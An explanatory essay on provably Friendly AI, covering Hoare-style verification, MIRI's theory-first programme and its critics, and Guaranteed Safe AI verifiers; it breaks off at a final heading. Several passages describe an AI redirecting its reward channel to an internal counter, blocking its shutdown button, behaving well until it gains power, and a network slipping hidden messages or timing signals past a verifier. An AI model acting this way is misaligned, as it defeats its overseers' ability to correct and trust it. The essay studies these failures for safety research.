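# Provably Friendly AI: what a correct theory would require of an AI's design, and what would verify it

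## What it means to prove that an AI is Friendly

Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very capable artificial intelligence that reliably acts for humanity's good, even as it rewrites its own code. The capital letter marks a technical sense, and a Friendly system need not be warm or sociable. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI "with benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". They wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a textbook passage quoted in the reference article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, treat this as a design problem. In their view, the builders know that they may make mistakes and that the machine will learn and change, so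 they must give it goals that stay friendly through those changes.

Yudkowsky tied Friendly AI to mathematical proof early on, which raises two questions. Would a correct formal theory of Friendliness determine the AI's architecture (its main parts and how they interact) and perhaps its code? And what evidence would show that the theory is correct and that the code conforms to it? Both answers depend on what the proof would establish, which is easier to see by starting with a program a few lines long.

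### A program that divides

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) proves a property of a program that divides whole numbers by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). The program then stops, having found that 17 divided by 5 is 3, remainder 2.

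A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do, against which someone can check it. Hoare's specification had two clauses: when the program stops, x = r + y × q, and r is smaller than y. A trial run with 17 and 5 confirms this for one pair of numbers. To establish it for every pair, Hoare used an *invariant*, a property that stays true through every step the system takes. Here the invariant is the equation x = r + y × q. It is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0. If it is true before a subtraction, it is true afterwards, because

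(r − y) + y × (1 + q) = r + y × q.

So both clauses hold when the program stops, because the equation is still true and the program stops only once r has fallen below y. The argument is the same length whether the loop runs three times or a billion times, which makes invariants attractive to anyone worried about a machine that repeatedly changes itself.

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, as Hoare did here. *Validation* means showing that the specification captures what people want. Suppose the user wanted division rounded to the nearest whole number. For 18 divided by 5, the user expects 4 but the program returns 3, even though the proof is correct. Hoare called a program's fit with its user's intentions its most important property, and he offered his method for cases where the user can write those intentions down as assertions about variables.

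Even this specification doesn't guarantee that the program finishes. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever. Hoare's theorem still holds, because it covers only runs that finish, but a program that only looped would also satisfy his formula. Hoare pointed out this limit himself and described the formula as a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. In *Euclidean division*, a version written for the verification tool Why3, Filliâtre ensures that the program finishes. He requires a divisor greater than zero and adds a quantity, the remainder, that shrinks on every pass and cannot drop below zero, so the loop has to end.

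Such gaps have undone serious work in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption system only by factoring a very large number, which mathematicians assumed to be hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's formal requirements had left out something that attackers can do. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) uses the case as a warning about its own field, and adds that Friendliness looks much harder to specify than security because the specification involves much philosophy, which humans are bad at.

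### Friendliness as an invariant

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divides the problem into three parts, from easiest to hardest. The first is keeping a well-specified invariant in place while an AI modifies its own goals, which Yudkowsky thought was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". The second is choosing something good for the AI to do. His own candidate was, roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. The third is designing a framework for the invariant that would not automatically wipe out the human species.

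Yudkowsky gives two examples of that last difficulty. An AI whose invariant refers to a reward button that satisfied users press may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers that represent its total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile may acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces spread across the solar system would satisfy. His list of ways a project could exterminate humanity therefore includes one in which the proofs succeed. In that scenario, the researchers have a theory that lets an AI improve itself by deduction with almost perfect reliability, but they don't understand enough to choose an invariant that does what they think it does.

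In a mailing-list message from January, *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) gave the definition on which most later discussion rests. He wrote that a technical definition of Friendliness would require stating an invariant and being able to prove that a "recursively self-improving optimizer" keeps to it. An optimizer is a system that searches for actions leading to some target, and a recursively self-improving one uses that ability to improve itself. Each rewrite of its code is much like a pass through Hoare's loop, so a property that no single rewrite can break will hold through any number of them.

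The risk of corrupting an AI's goals grows with the number of times it changes its code. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI making a million successive changes, none of which may be catastrophic. If each change had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals would survive intact would be about 1 in 22,000. Proof offers a way to avoid this accumulation of risk. In a September 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI reprints, Yudkowsky argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He valued proof for this reliability rather than for certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent for all anyone knows.

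The January message divides the work into four problems:

1. Describe a class of invariants precisely enough that one can prove that a self-improving optimizer stays within them.
2. Given such an invariant, devise an optimizer that proves of itself that it follows the invariant. The proof may rest on an assumption, for example that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent.
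3. Devise a formal procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

Describing the class of invariants and devising the optimizer lay the groundwork for verification. Translating intentions is a matter of validation, and Yudkowsky hoped that the AI itself would help to check the invariant against its programmers. No proof about the machine can show whether those intentions are good. The problems can't be separated, because the class of invariants has to be rich enough to express whatever the translation produces. A team that finished the mathematics of self-modification before adding the values might find that its mathematics could not express them.

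### Trying to be Friendly and succeeding

A proof about a program covers events in a computer, but Friendliness concerns what happens to people. In the essay *Knowability of FAI*, Yudkowsky therefore limits what one might prove to the claim that, as long as the chip's transistors work properly, the AI will always *try* to be Friendly. "Try" here is shorthand for the entire criterion by which the AI chooses its actions, including how it learns a model of the world from experience and how it picks out, within that model, the things its goals are about. All of this happens inside the chip. The theorem gives no assurance against cosmic rays that overwrite the program, or against an honest mistake about the world outside.

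The standard illustration is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Inspecting it might well have shown that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones, but nobody could have worked out from the inspection that it would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who used this example, expected strong guarantees about an AI's motives but not about its results, because a chip is an almost perfectly deterministic environment and the world is not. They also thought an AI could recover more easily from a failed tactic, by updating its model and trying something else, than from damage to its own goals, which it might no longer have any reason to repair.

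Restricting the theorem to what the AI tries to do makes it more attainable, but Friendliness, as most people would understand it, means acting for humanity's good and not merely intending to. Yudkowsky opened the 2005 message with a more ambitious goal, a model of the AI that puts essentially all of its probability on Friendly *outcomes*, given the starting code, the starting data and chips that perform as their designer promised. He wanted to quantify the chance of transistor errors and to require that a single flipped bit not destroy the system. But getting from trying to outcomes also requires premises about how accurate the AI's world model is and how competent its plans are, and inspecting the code cannot establish these premises because they are about the world.

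The restriction also doesn't remove the outside world from the problem entirely. A goal about old ladies crossing streets has to be linked to whatever in the AI's learned model represents old ladies and streets. The formal definition of "trying" has to cover that link, and the link can be wrong even when the theorem is true.

### A true theorem of no use

Yudkowsky gave an example built on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the greatest expected total future reward. Reward is just a number arriving at one of its inputs, the reward channel. In Yudkowsky's example, someone builds a physically possible, self-improving variant of AIXI, attaches a big green button to the reward channel, and proves that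 the machine will keep to the invariant "maximise the reward channel" through all its rewrites of itself.

The machine might then alter itself so that "reward channel" referred to an internal counter, which it could increase without effort. Whether this would break the theorem depends on how the formal definition identifies the channel. If the definition amounts to "the place in memory from which the decision procedure reads its reward", the counter fits it as well as the wire from the button did. Every step of the proof would remain valid and the machine would still satisfy the invariant, but the people at the button would no longer have any influence over it.

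One could fix the definition by tying it to the signal from the button, but Yudkowsky replied that AIXI working exactly as Hutter specified would be no better. It would rearrange everything within its reach, as far into the future as it could, to maximise the probability that the reward channel stays at its maximum, and it would give no weight to human lives. Unlike the definition based on the counter, the one based on the button matches what the programmers had in mind, but what they had in mind was a poor thing to maximise. Verification would catch neither the mismatch nor the poor choice of goal, just as Hoare's proof did not show what happens when y is 0.

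This is a thought experiment, and it gives no evidence of how often real systems would behave this way. It also does not show that a good invariant is impossible. But a theorem about a defined term is only as useful as the definition, and that logical point needs no experiment.

### Three ways a theory can constrain a design

Hoare's program suggests that even a correct definition of what a machine must do could settle little about how the machine does it. For any y above zero, only one quotient and one remainder satisfy his two clauses, so the specification fixes the program's answers. But ordinary long division satisfies it too, usually in far fewer steps. Hoare counted this as a benefit, because a programmer can replace one routine with another that meets the same criterion. A theory that also constrains architecture or code has to do so in one of three ways.

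A *necessity theorem* has the form "every system with this property has design D". Of the three, only this kind would show that a correct theory dictates the design, because it rules out every other design. For example, every correct division program must read every digit of x. If a program skipped a digit, it would return the same quotient and remainder for two numbers that differed only in that digit, but x = r + y × q gives a single x for any given y, quotient and remainder. This result applies to both repeated subtraction and long division, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. A necessity theorem can therefore be general and still give an engineer very little guidance.

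A *sufficiency theorem* runs in the opposite direction and has the form "every system of design D has this property". One example is Hoare's result about repeated subtraction, as repaired by Filliâtre. An engineer can use such a theorem to choose a design that works, but it doesn't show whether other designs work too. Long division may also be correct, but that would need a separate proof.

A *provability requirement* is a rule that designers impose on themselves to build only the kind of system about which they can find proofs. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on the risks of AI, explained the reasoning using a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It implies that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program performs even a simple function like multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they can understand.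 Similarly, civil engineers need only one bridge that they can predict will carry a 30-ton vehicle, and don't have to predict which of all possible structures would.

A provability requirement may exclude many designs that would have behaved well, and which designs it excludes changes as proof methods improve. Hoare found in 1969 that jumps and pointers, two common programming devices, made proofs very difficult. Programmers who wanted a proof had a reason to avoid them, even though many correct programs use them. The requirement can also apply to only part of a machine. MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AI, and mentioned a possible layered system in which designers make only the top control layer amenable to proof. This would constrain the architecture quite heavily but have little effect on most of the code.

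MIRI wrote in 2013, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Taken literally, this means that every unproved AI would fail, and MIRI offered no theorem to show that. A single unproved AI that turned out well by luck would refute the claim, but designers could still have good reason to insist on a proof. Yudkowsky was more careful in a 2008 post that MIRI reprints. He wrote that a mind whose changes to itself are provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic, was "the only way I can see" to hit such a narrow target. This is a judgement about which methods could work, and it supports requiring a proof.

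## The case for theory first: design the AI so that proofs about it are possible

Yudkowsky insists on proof mainly because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent 1% risk of corrupting the AI's goals, and nothing repairs the damage, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% after 10 rewrites, 37% after 100 and about 0.004% after 1,000.

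Now suppose the designers have one theory showing that no rewrite of a certain kind can corrupt the goals, and they are 99% sure the theory is right. If it is right, it covers the thousandth rewrite as well as the first. The 1% doubt counts only once, so the goals have a 99% chance of surviving however many rewrites follow. The designers are no surer of the theory than they were of a single rewrite in the other case, and they do better only because the risk no longer grows with each rewrite.

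Yudkowsky used this argument in 2013 against critics who thought he was chasing perfect safety. He replied that designers who ignored the method were practically certain to fail, though those who followed it could still fail too.

### What the arithmetic assumes

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three people who doubted their strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky defended his assumptions at length, and MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript of the conversation.

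The argument assumes that an AI rewrites itself many times, and not every change inside an AI counts as a rewrite. Yudkowsky distinguished changing code from learning something new within fixed algorithms. He worried most about the code that directly controls the AI's policies and its further self-modification, where one error can redirect everything that follows. An AI that learns for years within fixed code might go through very few such changes, so the argument applies only weakly to it. Steinhardt called self-modification a useful way to think about AI, but only one of several.

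The assumption that the risks are independent and constant matters even more. If every rewrite has to pass the same test, with the same blind spot, the failures are not independent, and a 1% doubt about the test would count only once, like the doubt about the theory. Proof is therefore not the only way to stop risks from accumulating. The risk might also shrink with each rewrite. If each version of the AI checked its successor twice as well as the last one had, the risks would be 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. They would never total more than 2%, leaving at least a 98% chance of survival after any number of rewrites. Nobody has shown that the risk would fall like this, and Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to operate under many conditions that its designers had never been able to vary.

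Yudkowsky based his case against repair on his view that an AI recovers more easily from mistakes about the world than from damage to its goals. Faulty beliefs lead to failed predictions, which the undamaged parts of the system can detect. But with goals, he wrote, "reality doesn't bite back," so if something altered a tenth of them, no failed prediction would expose the change.

Human overseers might still notice a corrupted goal. If they caught and reversed nine corruptions in ten, a 1% risk per rewrite would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of the original goals surviving 100 rewrites would rise from 37% to 90%. That chance would fall back to 37% after 1,000 rewrites, so repair only delays the problem. Repair also depends on an AI with corrupted goals letting people correct it. Yudkowsky gave the group the open problem of describing an agent that pursues a goal and can rewrite itself, but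 has no incentive to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed making shutdown a fixed constraint on whatever the agent maximised. Yudkowsky replied that such an agent could keep the button and still block people from pressing it, and Steinhardt agreed.

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to a machine that redesigns its own decision-making hundreds of times, with a risk that doesn't fall each time and nobody able to step in. It also gives no reason to think that a theory covering every rewrite exists. When MIRI tried to find one, it soon ran into the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a consistent reasoner has in trusting its own proofs.

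### Choosing an architecture for its guarantees

Muehlhauser argued that programmers who only want to solve a problem will use whatever works with the least design effort. Those who write autopilot software choose a very different architecture, because they need guarantees about what the system will and won't do. He expected the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities roughly as broad as a human's, to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and he thought nobody who started with safety in mind would build that.

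He didn't expect to rely on proof alone. He said MIRI's model was the engineering of a robot bound for Mars, where engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others and duplicate hardware in case of cosmic rays. Steinhardt objected that a Mars rover's designers can exploit an extremely restricted environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." Muehlhauser accepted the difference and concluded that a superintelligence would need much more work than a rover. Engineers already let a demand for guarantees shape a system's architecture, but the Mars comparison gives no evidence that the method extends to a machine that acts across the whole human world.

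Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a component that nobody understood in detail, such as a broad visual system that Google had built out of statistical learning. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy with that, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the module only formed beliefs. He was even less worried about components that search for proofs. If a separate checker verifies each proof, it doesn't matter what produced it, as long as the producer isn't a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its confinement. He refused to be this lenient about any part that generates policies by trial and error, especially policies for self-modification.

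On this view, a theory would require builders to separate the parts of the AI that form beliefs from the parts that choose actions and approve rewrites, and to concentrate the rigour on the latter. Builders who start with this plan can use opaque components in many places. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could impose a Friendly architecture on the whole of a large system that was opaque from the start, though a designer might salvage components from it.

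The AI would reason about the world with probabilities, and Yudkowsky wanted theorems about that reasoning rather than about the world. The designers couldn't prove that the AI updated its probabilities perfectly, because the computation is intractable, but they might prove that its approximation didn't lose accuracy each time it rewrote itself. He suspected that even this was too much to ask, so he settled for the weaker goal of showing that the AI could expect each rewrite to improve its reasoning, without a separate chance of error each time.

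He estimated that about 10% of the work would go into what he called the meta-utility function, the rule by which the AI would derive its goals from what it learned. The other 90% would go into building everything else so that this rule kept working as the AI improved itself. On that estimate, the need for stability would shape far more of the AI's design than the choice of values would.

### Solving the problem in principle first

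The MIRI researcher Nate Soares made a broader case for theory in the 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*. His case depends less on proof and applies even if the AI never rewrites itself. Soares divided open problems in AI into those that researchers could solve with unlimited computing power and those that they could not solve even then. For the first kind, researchers need only make the solutions practical. MIRI worked on the second kind.

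His example was a computer the size of Jupiter with the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. If the task had instead been to answer questions from an indestructible box that scored each answer, programmers would already have known a brute-force method, essentially a bounded version of AIXI. Such a program never needs to look inside its hypotheses about the box, because only the score matters. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan would probably be to open it and rig the score.

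The program would receive no score for making diamond, so it would have to find what in its own model of the world represents carbon atoms and the bonds between them, then estimate how much diamond each plan would produce. It would also have to keep track of diamond after it discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons and rebuilt its model. Nobody knew how to write such a program, however powerful the computer. Soares took this as a sign that the field lacked basic concepts, not just processing power.

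Soares supported this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, and chess moves don't. Claude Shannon's paper of 1950 explained how a computer could play perfectly, given enough time, by searching the tree of possible games. Deep Blue's victory took another 46 years. It never searched the full tree, but its designers relied on Shannon's concepts. Soares wrote that someone who knew only what Poe knew would probably not have been ready to start building a chess computer.

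He called testing essential but not sufficient. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the search's solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested the search on a simulated board that left out radio, they would not have discovered that it could go wrong this way.

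Soares expected this kind of theory to help people analyse AI systems "regardless of their architecture", as probability theory helps the builders of very different systems see where each will fail. He did not claim that any one design was compulsory. His historical cases are all successes, and they don't show how often engineers have built reliable things before understanding them. He conceded that neural-network researchers could have got quite far without formal probability theory. The later success of neural networks with language doesn't refute him, because he had counted language among the problems already solvable by brute force. His step from "nobody can solve this in principle" to "nobody is ready to build it safely" remains unproven, though he presented it only as likely.

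### Messier projects may finish first

In a 2013 critique written with Kaj Sotala, Joshua Fox accepted much of this but asked whether MIRI could finish in time. AGI projects of the day, such as OpenCog, were large, untidy systems of interacting parts. A team free to use any technique that worked would outpace one that waited for a theory, and the safe design would arrive too late to matter. So Fox wanted research on safety measures for the untidy systems as well.

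People at the institute had told Fox that safety research would give them a lead, because it forced them to settle architectural questions that any AGI builder had to answer. He doubted it. Researchers had built only toy systems from AIXI, and he expected any real machine based on a theory of Friendliness to depart just as far from the theory's mathematics. The proof might also be wrong, and it would not cover the compromises made in building the machine. So even a project with a theory would need the safeguards of an ordinary one.

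Fox also preferred a strategy with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to one with a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, which works out to an expected safety of 16% against 10%. But he allowed that theory might be the only hope, however slim, if the first AGI was sure to improve itself explosively soon after its creation.

Yudkowsky rejected the 40%. He said he had never seen a rough-and-ready safety scheme that would work, and had seen many that their inventors rated at 40% and he rated at zero. He argued that people who settled for 40% would not examine the problem closely enough to learn that their real chance was almost zero. He advised anyone who disagreed to isolate one subproblem, solve it and know that they had solved it. A defender of the critique replied that it had already granted the case of explosive self-improvement. The dispute was over whether the explosion had to come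 so soon, or whether a slower period would leave time to control imperfect systems while others finished the theory.

Neither side had data for its percentages. Fox's calculation favours the rough method only if his 40% is accurate, and Yudkowsky's zero was his judgment after reviewing many proposals. One participant in the exchange defended layers of imperfect safeguards because an AI would have to defeat all of them, which is harder than defeating one unless they always fail together. Another replied that a superhuman AI would make them fail together by finding a weakness that none of the designers had imagined. Relying on a single theory carries a similar risk that the calculation of accumulated errors leaves out. One mistake in the theory can spoil all thousand rewrites, even though its errors don't accumulate from one to the next.

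### Statistics, transparency and better tools

At the October meeting, Steinhardt objected that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, while logical ones were unlikely to reach human-level AI. The participants approved that wording for the summary that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript. Yudkowsky accepted statistical evidence when the cases were alike. If a thousand draws from a well-mixed barrel were all good, he would trust the next. But he argued that 10,000 trials in simulation followed by one in the real world are not draws from the same barrel, and that the change would be greatest when an AI became much more capable than the people who had tested it.

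Yudkowsky illustrated this with a smile-maximising AI, which makes people happy until it gains the means to produce smiles without people. Amodei and Steinhardt found the example implausible. They argued that the AI would need a detailed model of what pleases people to make them smile, and that a system too crude to tell smiles from happiness would break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference, but the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had seen it behave well without knowing the goal behind its behaviour. This answers the objection that the AI must be stupid, but leaves open how likely training is to produce such a goal. Steinhardt also argued that the world changes all the time, so no architecture that fails to cope with change would last.

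Amodei thought much of the disagreement came down to transparency. If engineers could make an AI display its plans and predictions in a form people understood, they could catch a bad plan before it was carried out. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier, but he didn't expect that. Researchers had always looked for algorithms that worked before looking for ways to interpret them, and when interpretation proved hard they used the algorithms anyway. He also believed the field was moving away from opaque neural networks ("They're still there but they lost, right?"), but Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

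Karnofsky wanted to wait. He thought Friendly AI was so hard that nobody had a realistic chance of solving it without better tools, and that the right place to study it was a future laboratory where researchers could "poke" an actual AI. Yudkowsky answered that once such tools existed, there might be no time left to use them, and that an AI capable of helping with the problem might not be safe to consult. Steinhardt proved right about neural networks. The question of timing was harder, and MIRI's later decisions bear on it.

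### MIRI's programme after 2013

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised reasoners and decision-makers. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, which Soares wrote in December 2020 had largely failed. By 2023 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that MIRI was parting ways with the agent foundations team. In the discussion afterwards, a commenter from inside MIRI said its leaders did not collectively have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, although he was glad it existed.

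In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, and that it had since turned to warning the public about the race to superintelligence. In its current description of itself, MIRI says that researchers are not on course to solve how to align superintelligent systems before companies build them, and that AI development should stop until they have. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the papers it was promoting in mid-2026 came from its Technical Governance Team, and six were for a workshop on technical AI governance.

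MIRI has not concluded from this that the programme was a mistake. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the agent foundations work "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to later thinking about agency. Sabien also called a research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. Influencing other researchers is a real result, but it is far less than a theory anyone could use to build a Friendly AI.

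More than a decade of work did not produce the theory, and other people's systems got far ahead of it. Karnofsky and Fox can fairly say they predicted this. The failure is evidence that the plan was not feasible, but it does not make the plan less necessary. Someone who still believes that only a thoroughly understood AI would be safe, but no longer expects anyone to achieve that understanding in time, has a straightforward reason to want people to stop building AI. MIRI's present position is close to that.

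### Was inscrutable AI inevitable?

In August 2025 a debate began over whether there had ever been an alternative to opaque systems. It started with a puzzle about Yudkowsky's complaint that modern AI consists of giant inscrutable matrices of numbers. An AGI has to know many facts, such as that tyres are usually black. If programmers write every such fact into the source code, the code becomes too long for anyone to follow. If they instead write a learning algorithm that discovers the facts, the algorithm may be short and clear, but the algorithm that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was short and clear too.

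Cole Wyeth had reached a similar conclusion that May in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. He relied on a theorem by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. An algorithm can therefore start out simple, but by the time it has learned enough to be generally intelligent, it will look like noise. Wyeth, who called the essay intuitive speculation, inferred that short code does little by itself to make an AI safe. Designers would have to build safety in, chiefly by choosing what the algorithm optimises, and he suspected that even simple algorithms could develop goals of their own as they learn.

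Others in the debate thought opacity had been unavoidable from the start, because perception means weighing enormous numbers of small pieces of evidence, and hand-written rules had been losing to numerical methods since the 1990s. Some replied that the world model could be opaque as long as the values were not. Still others compared safe AI to secure software, which programmers get by restricting how they write it rather than by trying to prove an existing program secure. On that view, a method that reliably produces safe AI may well exist, but nobody should expect to prove that the 175 billion parameters from an ordinary training run are harmless.

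Legg's theorem limits how simple a good predictor can be, but it doesn't show that the part of a machine that sets goals or approves rewrites must be equally complex. Yudkowsky had made much the same distinction in 2013, when he accepted an opaque vision module but rejected an opaque source of policies. The debate therefore undermines the hope of a fully legible AI, but it doesn't rule out the more modest plan of a legible core surrounded by opaque parts. No one has built a generally intelligent machine of that kind, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network will keep its goals separate from its beliefs.

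In January 2026, people still disagreed about how much this matters to MIRI's wider argument. Clara Collier, reviewing a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, had complained that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's conclusions had not. Sabien replied in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the choice between symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and deep learning had never been decisive for Yudkowsky. On this account, alignment would be hard even if builders thoroughly understood a machine's parts, and it is harder with networks that people train without understanding them. One critic answered that any claim about how dangerous a machine is must rest on how that machine works. Both points can be right, because opacity removes a means of checking an AI's goals, which supports Sabien, but doesn't show what those goals are.

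## The case for guaranteeing an AI's outputs instead of its inner workings

Yudkowsky was willing to leave a proof-searching component opaque if a separate checker verified its proofs. Other researchers have since proposed treating the whole AI much the same way. It could be a neural network that nobody understands, with goals that nobody has examined, as long as a checker confirmed that each of its proposals was safe before it took effect.

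Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also suspect that an AI's surroundings may be easier to describe than the AI. The rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, so people might be able to write down and check the rules of an environment even if they can't follow how the AI chooses its actions. They concede that whether this holds in a given field is an empirical question.

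### World model, specification and verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI. One is the *world model*, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. It takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Because it returns a set rather than a single distribution, the modellers don't have to put a probability on everything. They can leave open whether a person will go for a run this afternoon, for example, and require the guarantee to hold either way.

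The *safety specification* gives each policy a score between 0 and 1, relative to a world model. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on past observations and actions. The score might be the probability that nobody comes to harm. The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or estimates the score, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Ideally, Dalrymple and colleagues would have society decide collectively, through deliberation, how much risk is acceptable.

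### A worked example: insulin doses

Suppose an insulin pump for a person with diabetes uses an opaque network to propose doses. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and too low a level can be fatal. The figures below are illustrative.

1. A sensor reads a glucose level of 12 millimoles per litre, and the network proposes 3 units of insulin.
2. The world model puts the true level within 1 of the reading. Over the next four hours, each unit of insulin lowers the level by between 1 and 3, and exercise and everything else together lower it by at most 1.
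3. The specification requires the level to stay at 4 or above throughout those four hours.
4. The verifier works out the lowest level that the model allows. For a dose of d units, this is 12 − 1 − 3d − 1, or 10 − 3d. With 3 units the level could fall to 1, so the verifier rejects the dose.
5. The network proposes 2 units instead. The lowest possible level is now 4, so the verifier accepts and the pump delivers the dose.

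The rejected dose might have been harmless. If the reading was accurate, the patient rested, and each unit lowered glucose by 2, the level would have ended at 6. The verifier rejects the dose because the model also allows for a more sensitive patient.

This model ignores insulin that is still working from earlier doses. A network that proposed 2 units every ten minutes would pass each time, since the reading would hardly have changed. Within twenty minutes the patient would have received 6 units, enough to lower the level by as much as 18. The specification also lacks an upper limit on glucose. At a reading of 12, a dose of zero always passes, so the network could leave the patient's glucose dangerously high without breaking the rule. Adding an upper limit would help, though for some readings no dose may satisfy both limits.

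At a reading of 5, even a dose of zero fails, because the level could drop to 3 without any insulin. Rejecting the proposed dose then doesn't protect the patient, so the pump needs a backup that raises an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues call for backup systems for this reason. For example, a self-driving car isn't safe if it just switches off its controller while moving.

### From tests to proofs

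Few real systems allow such a tidy calculation, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of what they deliver. Applied to the pump, the scale looks roughly like this:

| Level | Kind of assurance | In the case of the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | Engineers trust the network |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised to standardised to randomised | Engineers try the network on simulated patients |
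| 4–5 | Automated searches for failures, from outside or using the network's internal states | A program hunts for readings that provoke an overdose |
| 6–7 | Searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | Confidence grows with computing time |
| 8 | A search with a known limit on what it has missed so far | Engineers know how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can reduce to 0 | A computer proves the dose safe in a detailed model of the body |
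| 10 | The same, with a proof that people can read and check | The calculation 10 − 3d |

They ask for level 8 or above when the stakes are high enough to require strong guarantees. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof of any length, so people need to understand only the checker.

World models and specifications have their own scales. World models range from none at all, through black-box simulators, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete statement, at level 7, of everything humans might want in every context. A level 3 specification, a hand-written limit on one narrow property, is enough for the pump, but friendliness would need something much closer to level 7. The scales also have to be considered together, because a level 9 proof about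 a black-box simulator is no more reliable than the simulator.

### What the approach constrains

The insulin calculation did not depend on the network. A hospital could replace the network with a better one, or even one trained by an attacker, and the lower limit would still hold as long as the model was right. The result is a sufficiency theorem about the whole pump, and it sets no requirements for the network's architecture or code.

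The requirements apply to everything around the network. The network must be able to control the pump only through the verifier, and the sensor, the model and the backup must all be trustworthy. The output must also be in a form the verifier can check. A dose is a number that the verifier can put into a formula. If the network could also send the patient messages, a suggestion to skip lunch might lower glucose as surely as a dose would, and the formula would not cover it.

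For harder problems, the verifier can't find a proof by itself, so the AI has to supply one with its proposal. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls the component that checks such proofs a gatekeeper. This lets an untrusted AI do difficult work while a simple program checks the result, but the gatekeeper rejects even a good proposal if it comes without a proof.

An AI can still exert influence through its choice among outputs that pass the check. At a reading of 12, the verifier would accept 0, 1 or 2 units, and a hostile network could always pick the least helpful. With more complex outputs, it might hide messages in its choice. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes also proving that the accepted answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter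 later pointed out that the AI could still signal through how much time or energy it used.

Ammann, another co-author of the paper, describes the approach as a high-security container for a powerful AI rather than a way of changing its goals. Yudkowsky's limited theorem is about what an AI tries to do, whereas the guarantee in Guaranteed Safe AI covers outcomes, and only those within the scope of the model and the specification.

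### Proving the infrastructure as well

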